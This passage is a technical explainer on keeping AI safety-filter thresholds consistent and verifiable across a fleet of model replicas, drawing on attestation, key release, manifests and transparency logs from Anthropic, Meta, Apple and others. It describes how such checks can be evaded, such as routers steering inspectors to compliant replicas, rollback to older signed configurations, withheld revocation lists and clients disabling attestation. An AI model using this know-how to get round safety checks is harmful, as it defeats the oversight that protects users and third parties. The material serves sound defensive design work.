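Suppose that two of the 200 replicas have drifted to a threshold of 0.99. An inspector sends requests through the router and asks for attestation evidence from whichever replica answers. If the router picks replicas at random, each request has a 1% chance of reaching a drifted one. The chance that 50 requests find at least one is

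1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs 299 requests.

An inspector who could choose the replicas would do better, because no check would be a repeat. Checking 50 different replicas gives a 44% chance of finding a drifted one, and checking 155 gives 95%. To establish that the whole fleet is correct, the inspector has to check all 200. Reaching all 200 takes about 1,176 requests on average with random routing.

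These figures assume that each request is routed independently. Some services tend to keep a user on the same server, which Anthropic calls "sticky" routing. If all 50 requests go to one replica, the chance of finding a drifted replica falls back to 1%.

An operator who controls the router can reduce the chance to zero. The router could recognise the inspector's account, or the request for evidence itself, and always choose a replica with a threshold of 0.80. The evidence would be genuine, and sending more requests wouldn't help.

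### Faults in part of a fleet

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected only some of the company's servers. The faults made Claude's answers worse and did not involve safety settings, but they show how hard a partial fault can be to find.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. Because routing was sticky, meaning that a user's later requests tended to go to the same servers, some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming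 tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

At a rate of 0.8%, there would have been a 33% chance that at least one of 50 independent requests reached a wrong server. The rate also depended on where customers bought access. On Google's Vertex AI, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so finding no errors there would have told testers very little about Anthropic's own service.

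A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Some answers to English prompts then contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Its evaluations had not detected the problems that users were reporting, and it now plans to run quality tests continuously on production systems.

Comparing configuration digests might not have caught either fault. The servers for longer inputs may have been configured as engineers intended, with the mistake in the routing. If engineers had approved the TPU misconfiguration as part of the deployment, every affected server would have matched its approved digest.

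Some settings cause errors when machines use different values, even though each value works if all the machines share it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues looked for such settings in five data-processing systems by rerunning existing tests with different values on different machines (*Finding Heterogeneous-Unsafe Configuration Parameters in Cloud Systems*, 2021). Their tool, ZebraConf, reported 57 settings, and the researchers confirmed 41 of them by hand. In one case, a storage server with a high bandwidth limit could overload one with a low limit, which then failed to send its progress reports on time.

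None of the five systems serves AI models, but a safety filter spread over several machines could have the same problem. Suppose one machine sends classifier scores as fractions, and another expects percentages and blocks anything above 80. A harmful prompt that scores 0.90 would pass. Ma and colleagues point out that checking one machine cannot find this kind of error, because each machine's value is valid on its own. An operator can prevent it by approving the settings of both machines together, as one safety configuration.

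### Where the match can be enforced

An operator can require the approved configuration digest at four points.

| Method | Who enforces it | What happens to a replica that starts with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Router admission | The router | It runs but receives no requests |
| Key release | The service that holds the model's decryption key | It cannot load the model |
| Coordinator and manifest | The coordinator and the machines that connect to the replica | It gets no certificate, so they refuse to connect |
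| Client check against a log | The customer's software | It receives no requests from that customer |

Companies have built working versions of all four, mainly to keep customers' data or model weights secret. The companies' documentation does not describe using any of them to check a classifier's threshold, so using them for safety settings is still a proposal. Jin and colleagues' signed proof that a guardrail ran is closer to this purpose, but it covers a single agent rather than a fleet.

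All four methods depend on the hardware that signs the evidence and on a loader that hashes the values in use. Each adds something else the operator or customer has to trust.

### Admission by the router

For safety settings, the router would admit replicas as follows:

1. The router requests fresh evidence from each replica, including its configuration digest and public key.
2. It verifies the evidence and compares the digest with the approved one.
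3. If they match, the router adds the replica to its list and encrypts requests with that public key.
4. The router repeats the check at intervals and removes any replica that fails.

In the example, 198 replicas pass. The other two keep running but receive no requests, and the service loses 1% of its capacity.

Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models, has built a router of this kind. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the router runs in its own TEE and checks each model server's hardware evidence against the expected measurement, which it takes from a signed release recorded in a public log. It repeats the check periodically and whenever a server's encryption key changes.

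The measurement also covers a configuration file. Tinfoil puts the file's hash in the kernel's startup options, and when the server starts, measured software checks that the file on disk has that hash. The file specifies the model, the container images and the computing resources. The measurement would also cover a blocking threshold written into such a file.

Tinfoil also limits who can change what the router accepts. The router program contains a fixed list that matches each model to the repository where its releases are published. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply only the addresses of possible model servers, so if an employee added a drifted server's address, the router would reject that server's evidence. Changing the list requires a new router program, which customers can detect because its measurement is different.

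The router accepts the latest release in the repository. Anyone who can publish a release could therefore set the threshold to 0.99 and get servers that match that release admitted, although the release would appear in the public log.

This design also helps with the sampling problem. The router publishes a list showing which servers it has admitted, which measurements it expects and which servers failed. An inspector who has verified the router can read the state of the whole fleet from this list. The inspector still has to trust the router's code, because Tinfoil restricts connections to the model servers, so an outsider may be unable to check them directly.

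The admission rule only protects requests that pass through the router, so it has no effect if engineers reach a drifted replica through a test address. The router must also match each type of traffic to the right configuration. In Anthropic's misrouting fault, a router that accepted any approved configuration would still have sent short requests to the servers for long ones. The router's own safety settings, such as a list of accounts exempt from filtering, belong in the safety configuration too.

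### Releasing the model's key

A replica without the model's weights cannot answer anyone, whichever route a request takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to give the weights only to approved software. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) The design works in five steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights. The host can store and copy the encrypted file but cannot read it.
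2. The replica starts in a TEE, creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed evidence.
3. The key service checks the evidence against its policy.
4. If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the replica's public key and sends it.
5. The replica recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The paper uses this design to protect model weights and user data. To bind safety settings as well, the operator would add the approved configuration digest to the policy in step 3. A replica that started with a threshold of 0.99 then could not decrypt the weights.

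NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents a reference architecture based on the same idea. It uses Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that start together) in its own confidential virtual machine. A key broker releases the model's key after checking the machine's evidence. NVIDIA warns that the architecture does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application, so an attacker might still raise the threshold after the machine receives the key.

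#### What the policy has to cover

The policy must identify the settings as well as the machine. Confidential AI, which makes a version of Kubernetes for TEEs, treated a whole server as one confidential virtual machine. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two pods on the same server produced the same attestation, even if they ran different programs. A policy based on that attestation alone would have let either pod obtain the other's secrets.

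The company's solution also checks each container's image and command line. A pod that runs the right image with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. If the threshold were one of those arguments, a pod that set it to 0.99 would fail the check.

c8s may not detect a changed value in an environment variable. Its documentation (Confidential AI, 2026) lists checks on variable names but does not mention their values. The drifted replica from the startup-check example, where a leftover variable changed a setting from 0.80 to 0.99, might therefore receive the key.

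#### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the model owner's administrator account could access the key with "a simple policy edit". The same account might also let the attacker delete the requirement for a particular configuration digest.

The model's owner can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the risk of an attacker editing the cloud policy, but the owner then has to protect the keys and the connection, and write software that checks evidence correctly. The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE so the key never leaves it, which is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage. According to the paper, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require running the key service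 inside the TEE.

The paper also recommends logging every use of the key and suggests that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline until a replica needs it. A fleet that adds replicas automatically would have to bring the service online often.

#### Who is bound by it

Key release restricts only people who do not already have the weights. The company that trained the model normally has an unencrypted copy, which it could load on a server with any threshold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention ways to prevent this, such as destroying the unencrypted copy or training the model inside a TEE, but do not include them in their design.

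The method therefore suits a cloud partner or a customer that runs someone else's model better. Anthropic's requirements for such partners are contractual, as described earlier. Key release would also let the model's owner withhold the weights from any replica that did not start with the approved safety configuration.

### After a replica has the key

Used alone, key release checks a replica's configuration only at startup. Once a replica has decrypted the weights into memory, it no longer needs the key service, so it can keep answering requests even if its threshold changes to 0.99 at 9:20. Deleting the key from the service would affect only replicas that requested it later.

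A restart clears a replica's memory, so the replica has to provide attestation evidence again before it can load the model. Suppose the operator restarts each of 200 replicas once a day, spreads the restarts evenly, and needs ten minutes to load the model each time. A restart then begins every 7.2 minutes, and an average of 1.4 replicas are out of service at any moment, reducing capacity by 0.7%. With daily restarts, a change made in memory can last at most 24 hours, so it can affect about as many requests as a change that a daily check would catch.

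An intruder who controls a replica may be able to stop it from restarting. The operator can limit this risk by giving each replica a certificate that expires after, say, an hour. The replica must send new evidence to get another.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The replica starts with 0.80 | It receives the key and a one-hour certificate |
| 9:20 | The loader applies a file with 0.99 | The replica keeps serving |
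| 10:00 | The certificate expires, and the new evidence contains the digest for 0.99 | The replica gets no new certificate, and the router stops using it |

The replica answers 120,000 requests with the wrong threshold in those 40 minutes. If changes happen at random moments, the average is 90,000 requests and the worst case is 180,000.

This works only if the new evidence includes a register that the loader extends at every load. With only a launch measurement, the replica would still get its new certificate at 10:00. Neither kind of evidence would reveal a change made directly in memory.

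The router also has to close open connections when the certificate expires. Software usually checks a certificate only when it opens a connection, so a connection opened at 9:55 could otherwise stay in use after the certificate expires at 10:00.

### One coordinator and one manifest

An operator can have a coordinator check every replica, instead of having the router and the key service check each one separately. The coordinator holds a manifest, a file that lists everything an approved deployment may contain, and issues a certificate to each replica that matches it.

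Edgeless Systems has built such a system for Kubernetes, called Contrast. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* and the product's other guides, it works as follows:

1. The operator uploads the manifest to the Coordinator, which runs in a TEE. The manifest contains the expected launch measurements and the hashes of the permitted configuration documents.
2. When a replica starts, the processor signs a report that contains its launch measurement and, in a separate field, the hash of its configuration document.
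3. A program in the replica hashes the document itself and stops the startup if the result differs from the hash in the report.
4. The Coordinator compares the launch measurement and the hash with the manifest.
5. If both match, the Coordinator issues a certificate, and the replica's main software starts.
6. Other machines in the deployment check the certificate before they exchange data with the replica.

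Contrast's configuration document lists the container images that may run, the environment variables the replica may use and the outside storage it may reach. An operator could add the safety configuration to this document. If the two drifted replicas then started with a threshold of 0.99, they would have the wrong hash and the Coordinator would reject them. The certificate check in step 6 is optional for each program, so the operator also has to switch it on for the router.

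#### One check for the whole deployment

With this arrangement, outsiders don't need to sample the fleet. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains that the Coordinator's evidence and the manifest together amount to one attestation statement for the entire deployment. The Coordinator also checks new replicas that start when demand rises.

A customer still has to read the manifest, because it can permit several configuration documents, and one of them might have a threshold of 0.99. The customer also needs a genuine copy of the checking tool, because the tool contains the Coordinator's expected measurements. To guard against attacks that pass off one machine's evidence as another's, Edgeless Systems recommends listing the permitted machines in the manifest unless the customer trusts the whole network.

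The operator could change the manifest after the customer has checked it. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* describes a defence in which the Coordinator replaces its certificate-signing key each time someone updates the manifest. Customers who do not trust the operator should accept only certificates signed with the key that was current when they checked the manifest. A customer who had approved a manifest with a threshold of 0.80 would then refuse replicas certified under a later manifest with 0.99.

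By default there is only one Coordinator, and after it restarts, a person has to give it a secret before it can issue certificates again. Until then, running replicas keep their certificates, but new ones cannot join. Edgeless Systems advises running at least three Coordinators, which can restore one another automatically.

#### How long the certificates last

Contrast's certificates do little to limit drift after startup. A replica's certificate is valid for a year, and the Coordinator's certificates for ten years. Edgeless Systems chose these periods to be longer than a replica is likely to run.

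An operator can shorten certificate lifetimes in practice by uploading the same manifest again, which makes the Coordinator change its signing key. As Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains, running replicas do not fetch new certificates automatically, so the operator must also restart them. The restart reloads the configuration document and repeats the attestation.

SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities, uses much shorter periods. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* gives a default lifetime of one hour for certificates from SPIRE, the software that implements the standard. SPIRE issues each certificate after assessing the program and its environment.

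The usual check would not detect the drifted replicas, though. According to *Workload Identity*, a guide from the identity software vendor SecureW2, SPIRE compares details such as the program's user ID, its Kubernetes labels or its image hash. A replica with a threshold of 0.99 in an environment variable can match on all of these, so it would receive a new certificate every hour. To bind safety settings, the operator would have to add the configuration digest to the details SPIRE compares, and obtain it from a source the replica cannot forge.

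Confidential AI's software combines hardware evidence with certificates that the replicas renew, but its documentation for version 0.2.4, from August 2026, lists several gaps. Until the operator specifies the expected measurements, machines in the cluster accept any peer with a genuine TEE, including one with the wrong software. When one machine connects to another, it checks who issued the other's certificate but does not recheck the measurement, because none of the supplied configurations turns on that option. Anyone adapting such a system for safety settings would have to change these defaults.

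### Clients that check a public log

With the other three methods, customers rely on a machine in the operator's service to reject drifted replicas. Customers can also decide for themselves which replicas to reject. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, to work this way. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. The list is a transparency log, an append-only record from which nobody should be able to remove an entry unnoticed.

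A version for safety settings would have four steps:

1. The operator publishes the approved configuration digest in the log before any replica uses it.
2. The customer's software obtains evidence from a replica, and checks the signature and the nonce.
3. It looks for the replica's configuration digest in the log.
4. If the digest is there, the software encrypts the request with the public key from the evidence.

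A replica that started with a threshold of 0.99 has a digest that is not in the log, so it receives nothing. A dishonest router cannot get around this by sending the request to a drifted replica, because that replica lacks the private key to read it. Steering inspectors towards good replicas is also less useful if every customer's software makes the same check.

Private Cloud Compute has a related goal called non-targetability: an attacker should not be able to single out one user's requests. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security company, describes the idea as new to machine learning. Applied to safety settings, non-targetability would make it harder to give an inspector special treatment.

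#### Customers who want the weaker filter

Checks by customers work well for privacy because customers want to protect their own data. But a customer who wants a harmful answer would prefer a replica whose safety settings have drifted.

Software from Prem, a company that offers confidential AI models, refuses to send a request until attestation has passed, but a customer can turn this check off with a single option. That option is reasonable for privacy, because customers who skip the check mostly endanger themselves. A safety filter also protects other people, so the operator needs a method that does not depend on the user's cooperation, such as router admission or key release. Client checks are still useful to a school or company that wants assurance about the filter its own users will get.

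Even an honest customer's check has limits. Prem's software reuses a successful result for 30 seconds to save time. Prem also says that a pass does not prove every detail of how its service distributes requests.

#### What the log establishes

A log entry shows that the operator published a digest, but not that the settings behind it are good. An operator could publish the digest of a configuration with a threshold of 0.99, and customers' software would accept that configuration. Someone therefore has to examine the settings behind each digest.

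Publishing the full safety configuration would let anyone inspect it, but might also help attackers. Publishing only its digest does not necessarily keep a threshold in the configuration secret. If the threshold is between 0.00 and 1.00 and has two decimal places, it has only 101 possible values, so an attacker who knows all the other settings can hash every version and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the configuration before hashing it, and giving that number only to auditors.

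Customers also have to trust whoever controls the keys that sign the evidence. Trail of Bits points out that Apple effectively owned those keys when Private Cloud Compute launched, which limited what attestation could guarantee to users. A model operator that used another company's chips could not sign false hardware evidence without that company's keys.

Some checks can happen after a request. Tinfoil's *Verification Types* describes an approach in which servers commit evidence to an append-only log and auditors examine it later. An audit could reveal that a replica had used the wrong configuration last week, but it would not have stopped the replica from answering requests.

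### Fleets with mixed hardware

Large services often run on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Google Cloud, the service uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip there. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is also keeping its original servers, which use Apple's chips, in operation.

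Different hardware needs different firmware and often a different kernel, so correctly configured replicas can have different platform measurements. Suppose 120 of the 200 replicas use AMD processors and 80 use Intel processors, with three approved firmware versions for each. If the safety settings are part of the platform measurement, the operator needs six reference values. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 changes all six. When a replica has an unexpected value, the operator cannot tell from the value alone whether the firmware or the threshold is different.

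With a separate configuration digest, the operator keeps six reference values for the platforms and one for the safety configuration. Lowering the threshold changes only the safety configuration's value. The verifier can also confirm directly that all 200 replicas have the same settings, because the digest does not depend on the processor.

Contrast's manifest already lists platform measurements and configuration hashes separately, and both AMD's and Intel's reports have a field for the configuration hash. The host, which the customer may not trust, fills in this field when the replica starts. If the host supplied an altered configuration document with the approved hash, the program inside the replica would find the mismatch and stop. If it supplied the altered document's own hash, the Coordinator would reject the replica.

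Some software supports several kinds of processor but not a fleet that mixes them. Confidential AI's software works with AMD and Intel processors, but when it runs each pod as its own confidential virtual machine, every machine in a cluster must use the same kind of processor. An operator with both kinds would need two clusters and would have to check that both clusters used the same configuration digest.

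For AI chips without their own TEE, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe connecting the chip to a TEE on the main processor. They warn that this is "not airtight", partly because data passes between the two unencrypted. Software on the main processor could still measure the safety configuration, but this would provide less evidence about the chip that runs the model or the classifier.

The same settings can also have different effects on different hardware. Another fault described in Anthropic's postmortem came from a bug in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the TPUs. An operation that finds the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

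A compiler bug could also make a classifier score the same prompt differently on different hardware. If a prompt scores 0.90 on a GPU and 0.70 on another chip, a threshold of 0.80 would block it on the GPU but let it through on the other chip, even though both replicas have the approved configuration digest. The operator should therefore run the startup check's test prompts on every type of hardware.

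The operator can reasonably leave performance settings out of the safety configuration if they have to vary between machines, as the amount of memory and the number of parallel tasks do. But some compiler options could change a classifier's score. Anthropic traced an earlier error, in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared, to an option that let some calculations use higher precision than others. The operator could record such options in a separate digest for each type of hardware, and require both that digest and the common one before admitting a replica.

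## How can a fleet change its settings and stay bound?

When the operator changes a setting, a fleet that admits only replicas with the approved configuration digest has to accept both the old and new digests for a while. Suppose attackers find a way around the classifiers, and the operator lowers the blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, which changes the digest. If the router switched to the new digest immediately, it would remove all 200 replicas, because they still use 0.80. If it kept only the old digest, it would reject every replica that started with 0.75. The operator also has to make sure that the router later stops accepting the old digest.

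### From version 7 to version 8

Call the configuration with a threshold of 0.80 version 7 and the one with 0.75 version 8. Suppose the operator has 20 spare servers, and a new replica needs ten minutes to load the model. The change could go as follows:

1. Sign and log version 8. The people who approve configurations sign it, and the operator adds its digest to the transparency log.
2. Allow both versions. The operator adds the new digest to the accepted list in the router, the key service and anywhere else that checks it.
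3. Start new replicas. At 10:00, 20 replicas start with version 8 on the spare servers. They pass their checks at 10:10.
4. Move traffic. The router sends new requests to these 20 and stops using 20 of the old replicas, which finish their current answers and shut down. This frees 20 servers for the next batch. The operator repeats steps 3 and 4 until 200 new replicas are serving.
5. Withdraw version 7. The operator removes its digest from every accepted list.
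6. Stop the old replicas. The last 20 shut down, and any that the operator overlooked fail their next check.

| Time | Versions accepted | Replicas serving with version 7 | Replicas serving with version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 7 and 8 | 200 | 0 |
| 10:10 | 7 and 8 | 180 | 20 |
| 10:50 | 7 and 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 11:30 | 7 and 8 | 20 | 180 |
| 11:40 | 8 | 0 | 200 |

The order of these steps matters. The first new replicas could not decrypt the model if they started before the key service accepted version 8, and the fleet would lose half its capacity if the operator withdrew version 7 at 10:50.

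The stricter threshold does not fully protect the service until every replica has been updated. A prompt that scores 0.78 gets past version 7 but not version 8. At 11:30, with 90% of the fleet updated, each attempt still has a 10% chance of reaching an old replica if the router picks at random, and the chance of reaching at least one in seven attempts is more than 50%. Against someone who keeps trying, the fleet is about as weak as the weakest configuration still in service. When a change loosens a filter, the new version is the weaker one, so the exposure begins when the first batch is updated.

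### Old versions with valid signatures

Withdrawing version 7 takes a separate step because its signature remains valid. In a rollback attack, someone who controls a server could start a replica with a saved copy of last year's version 6, which had a threshold of 0.90. The hardware evidence would correctly identify version 6, whose digest is still in the transparency log. A verifier that checks only the signature, the evidence and the log entry would accept this replica.

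The simplest defence is the minimum version number from the startup check. If the operator raises it to 8, versions 6 and 7 fail at once, provided the attacker can't change the number.

A minimum version also restricts honest operators. If they raise the minimum to version 8 and then find that version 8 blocks too many harmless requests, they can't go back to version 7. They can publish the old threshold of 0.80 again as version 9, which gives the reversal its own signature and log entry.

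Expiry limits how long a verifier accepts a configuration after someone signs it. With a 30-day limit, last year's version 6 would fail even if the verifier never received an instruction to reject it. But if the approvers signed version 7 a week ago, it would pass for another 23 days. The operator must also sign the current configuration again before it expires, or the whole fleet will fail its checks. The verifier also needs a clock that the attacker can't turn back.

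With revocation, the operator publishes a signed list of withdrawn digests, and the verifier rejects anything on it. This can remove a single bad version, such as version 8, and leave version 7 in use, which a minimum version number cannot do. An attacker might withhold the latest list and supply an older one that doesn't include the withdrawn version, so the list needs its own expiry time.

### How Meta's Private Processing starts a server

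Meta uses expiry, revocation and minimum firmware versions in Private Processing, a system that lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise messages or suggest wording. The system is designed to do this without giving Meta access to the messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes the design. Although Meta built the system for privacy, it records system prompts and certain thresholds as separate items, which a safety configuration would also need.

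The servers are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs where necessary. An orchestrator receives each request, and other machines, called predictors, run the language models. Each machine starts through a chain of checks:

1. AMD's launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's startup options and a small initial file system.
2. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and compares it with the actual one.
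3. The main file system supplies two programs, a package loader and an attestation agent.
4. A machine with a GPU compares the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's reference values, and shuts down if they differ.
5. The machine loads further items, such as the application's container, models and prompts, only after checking each one's measurement and the proof that it is in the log.

The host passes packages to the loader through a shared folder, so it might try to replace a file after the loader has checked it. To prevent this, the loader can copy the file into the virtual machine and then measure the copy, which is the order Meta gives. Once the application's container has started, nobody can change it without resetting the machine, which Meta says avoids the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. This rule applies only to the container, but Meta promises that prompts and other separately loaded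 items will be verified before they load.

Files that never need updating arrive through a channel that closes before the first user request. A second channel stays open for files that need updates, such as the revocation list, and the machine validates each file before copying it into memory.

### Separate entries for prompts and thresholds

Before Meta puts a new item into service, it sends the item's digest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs the digest and adds it to a log. Each item belongs to a namespace, a category with its own rules. The twelve namespaces include the orchestrator's base image, its container, its prompts, the language model and "integrity_rules", which Meta describes as "thresholds for integrity checks". That description is too short to show whether these thresholds work like a classifier's blocking threshold.

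Separate entries let Meta release a new prompt without releasing a new base image. They also let a phone accept an orchestrator only if its proofs come from the orchestrator's namespaces, so a genuine, correctly logged predictor could not take its place. Each verifier policy also lists the items that the evidence must include. For safety settings, such a list would prevent a replica from passing if its evidence omitted the threshold.

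Meta handles log filters differently, by building them into the base image. These filters determine which log messages may leave the machine, and changing one requires a code change, a review and a new image. Meta does this to keep private messages from leaking into the logs. A safety operator would worry more about somebody switching logging off, but building the setting into the image would make that harder too.

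### Fresh evidence for each connection

The attestation agent produces new evidence every time a caller (a phone or another machine) connects. It creates a key pair, then bundles the caller's nonce with log proofs for the machine and the items it has loaded. The AMD chip signs a report that contains a hash of this bundle and a hash of the public key. The caller checks the signature, the nonce, the proofs and the revocation list before it sends any messages.

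Orchestrators and predictors check each other the same way. A phone therefore relies on the orchestrator's measured code to check the other machines that help answer a request, so it doesn't need to examine each one itself.

During an update, the two sides may have different minimum acceptable versions. Meta resolves this with a "most restrictive policy". The phone sends its current time, its minimum firmware versions and the log keys it trusts. When the orchestrator checks other machines, it uses the later of the two times and the higher of the two minimum versions, so a phone with a slow clock can't cause it to accept expired items. In the fleet of 200, under a similar rule, a machine whose own list still allowed version 7 would have to apply a router's minimum of version 8.

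AMD provides a separate defence against old firmware. The chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and the firmware's version numbers. According to Meta, this proves the firmware's patch level and prevents rollbacks.

The measurements in this evidence still date from when the machine loaded its software. Meta regularly reboots every virtual machine in the system, which renews the measurements. To update the software, it starts new virtual machines with the new version, redirects new traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones, as in the change from version 7 to version 8.

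### How long can a withdrawn setting last?

Meta publishes its revocation list every three hours, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours. Elsewhere, the white paper says the lists are "refreshed daily". Base images expire after weeks, because Meta releases new ones weekly. Models expire after months. The paper gives no figure for prompts or integrity thresholds, but says that expiry depends on how often Meta expects to release each kind of item.

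Meta does not publish an estimate of how long phones might accept a withdrawn setting, but one can be inferred from these figures. Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 12:00 and Meta withdraws a threshold at 12:05. The next list, at 15:00, reflects the withdrawal. If the machines receive that list promptly, phones start rejecting the threshold a little under three hours after Meta withdrew it.

Suppose a dishonest host withholds the 15:00 list. The machine can keep presenting the 12:00 list, which doesn't mention the threshold, until that list's signature expires at 12:00 the next day. The phone would keep accepting the threshold for 23 hours and 55 minutes after the withdrawal. A machine that refreshed its list only once a day could cause a similar delay without any dishonesty.

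| Situation | Longest time that new connections accept the withdrawn item |
|---|---|
| Every machine promptly uses each new list | About 3 hours |
| A machine uses an old list until it expires | About 24 hours |
| Meta does not revoke the item, and it is a base image | Weeks |
| Meta does not revoke the item, and it is a model | Months |

These limits apply to new connections, so a phone that connected just before the deadline could keep using the old setting until its session ended. The estimate also assumes that Meta adds the item to the next list and that the clocks are right. To keep reliable time, the virtual machine gets an authenticated timestamp when it starts, then counts forward with an AMD timer that the host can't influence.

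At 50 requests a second, one replica would handle 540,000 requests in three hours and 4.32 million in a day. A day's delay may be tolerable for a private summary of someone's messages, but it would be long for a safety threshold that attackers had already learned to exploit. An operator could shorten the delay by publishing lists more often and letting each one expire sooner, but an outage of the signing service would then also stop the fleet sooner.

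Somebody also has to decide which items belong on the revocation list. Meta mentions revoking accidental releases and images that outsiders could exploit. A prompt that Meta simply replaced with a better one might not be listed, and could remain acceptable until it expired. An operator using this method for safety settings should revoke every old configuration that is weaker than the current one, even if it contained no mistakes.

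### What outsiders can check

Meta promises to let eligible researchers inspect the system's programs, revocation lists and authorised host identities, but models and system prompts remain private. Researchers can therefore see from the log when a prompt's digest changed, but can't read the prompt. Meta's list of five artifact types doesn't mention the integrity thresholds, so it is unclear whether researchers could inspect them. An outside auditor would need the threshold values to tell whether a new digest meant a stricter or weaker filter.

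Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root hash, like the one over Cohere's file system. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can confirm that the log still contains every earlier entry. According to a footnote in the white paper, Meta instead uses a simple log that a third party maintains. Cloudflare numbers its signatures in sequence, so a missing number would be suspicious, but outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to alter the record.

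WhatsApp can give users a report on their own requests, though this is off by default. The report contains the attestation evidence for each machine that processed a request, digests of certain items that the machine had loaded, and the time of Cloudflare's signature. A similar record would be useful during a change of safety settings, when two people who send the same prompt at the same moment may be subject to different thresholds. It would show afterwards which version of the settings applied to each of them.

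### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple locks the code on its servers more strictly. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, every program that can run on a server must be in a trust cache, a signed list that Apple has approved for that machine. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the machine is running. The attestation evidence covers all the code, and models have the same integrity protection as the operating system's files.

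Some configuration can still change while a machine is running. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, captured the contents page of Apple's security guide. According to that copy, the service has "runtime-configurable properties" and downloadable assets that affect how a machine behaves between restarts. The guide has one appendix on the system configuration and another on the programs that accept configuration updates while running. It is unclear from the contents page whether such an update changes the machine's evidence. If a blocking threshold were one of these properties, locking the code alone would not lock the threshold.

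*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) objects that Apple's log can establish that a server runs an authorised release, but doesn't automatically prove how each runtime configuration, model or other non-code asset affects privacy.

Apple does let researchers investigate that by publishing the software images and providing a virtual research environment that simulates a server on a Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that inspection is necessary even with strong encryption, because the server has to read a request to answer it and only its software can ensure that it deletes the request afterwards. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards for finding configuration flaws that expose user data.

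Apple describes its log as tamper-proof. Apple and Meta both control which machines may join their fleets. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and several of its teams check the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. The server receives the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks. Meta records the certificates of its AMD chips in the log.

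Since Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, some of the evidence has depended on other companies' hardware keys. This partly addresses Trail of Bits' objection that Apple owns the attestation keys. But Apple still approves the software, and *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains.

### Emergency changes

The rollout from version 7 to version 8 took 100 minutes, which may be too slow during an attack. The measured loader described earlier could apply a new file without restarting the replicas. The operator could also stop the service, which is drastic but carries no risk of introducing a bad configuration in a hurry. Meta says it will consider disabling Private Processing and the features that depend on it if a vulnerability weakens its guarantees and no fix is close.

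Many companies keep "break-glass" access for emergencies, which gives administrators broad control of live servers. Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit what people do with such access while they use it. For example, an administrator who backs up a server during an outage might accidentally copy private data. Apple's design therefore excludes remote shells, which let an administrator type commands into a server from elsewhere. Meta also disables remote logins, and its engineers diagnose faults with a small set of commands that are part of the measured software.

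Without a remote shell, an administrator who wants to change a safety setting during an outage has to use a signed configuration, which takes longer but leaves a record.

The operator also has to decide who may sign. When Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025, it said that any change to the build process or its products required several engineers. Such a rule protects running servers only if they can't load anything that bypasses it. xAI said that somebody got around its review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025. If a measured loader required signatures from two people, one insider or one stolen key would not be enough to install a new prompt or threshold.

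Two signatures may be hard to get at three in the morning, so an operator could make the requirement depend on whether a change makes the settings stricter or looser. One engineer on call might be allowed to stop the service or lower the threshold to no less than 0.60. The lower limit is necessary because a threshold of 0.00 would block every prompt. Raising the threshold or turning off a classifier would require two signatures, at least one from outside the team that keeps the service running, because that team has a strong reason to put availability first. Neither Meta's paper nor Apple's describes such a rule.

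An emergency configuration should also expire quickly, perhaps after 24 hours, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent. Somebody must have a replacement with a higher version number ready by then, or the replicas will fail their checks.

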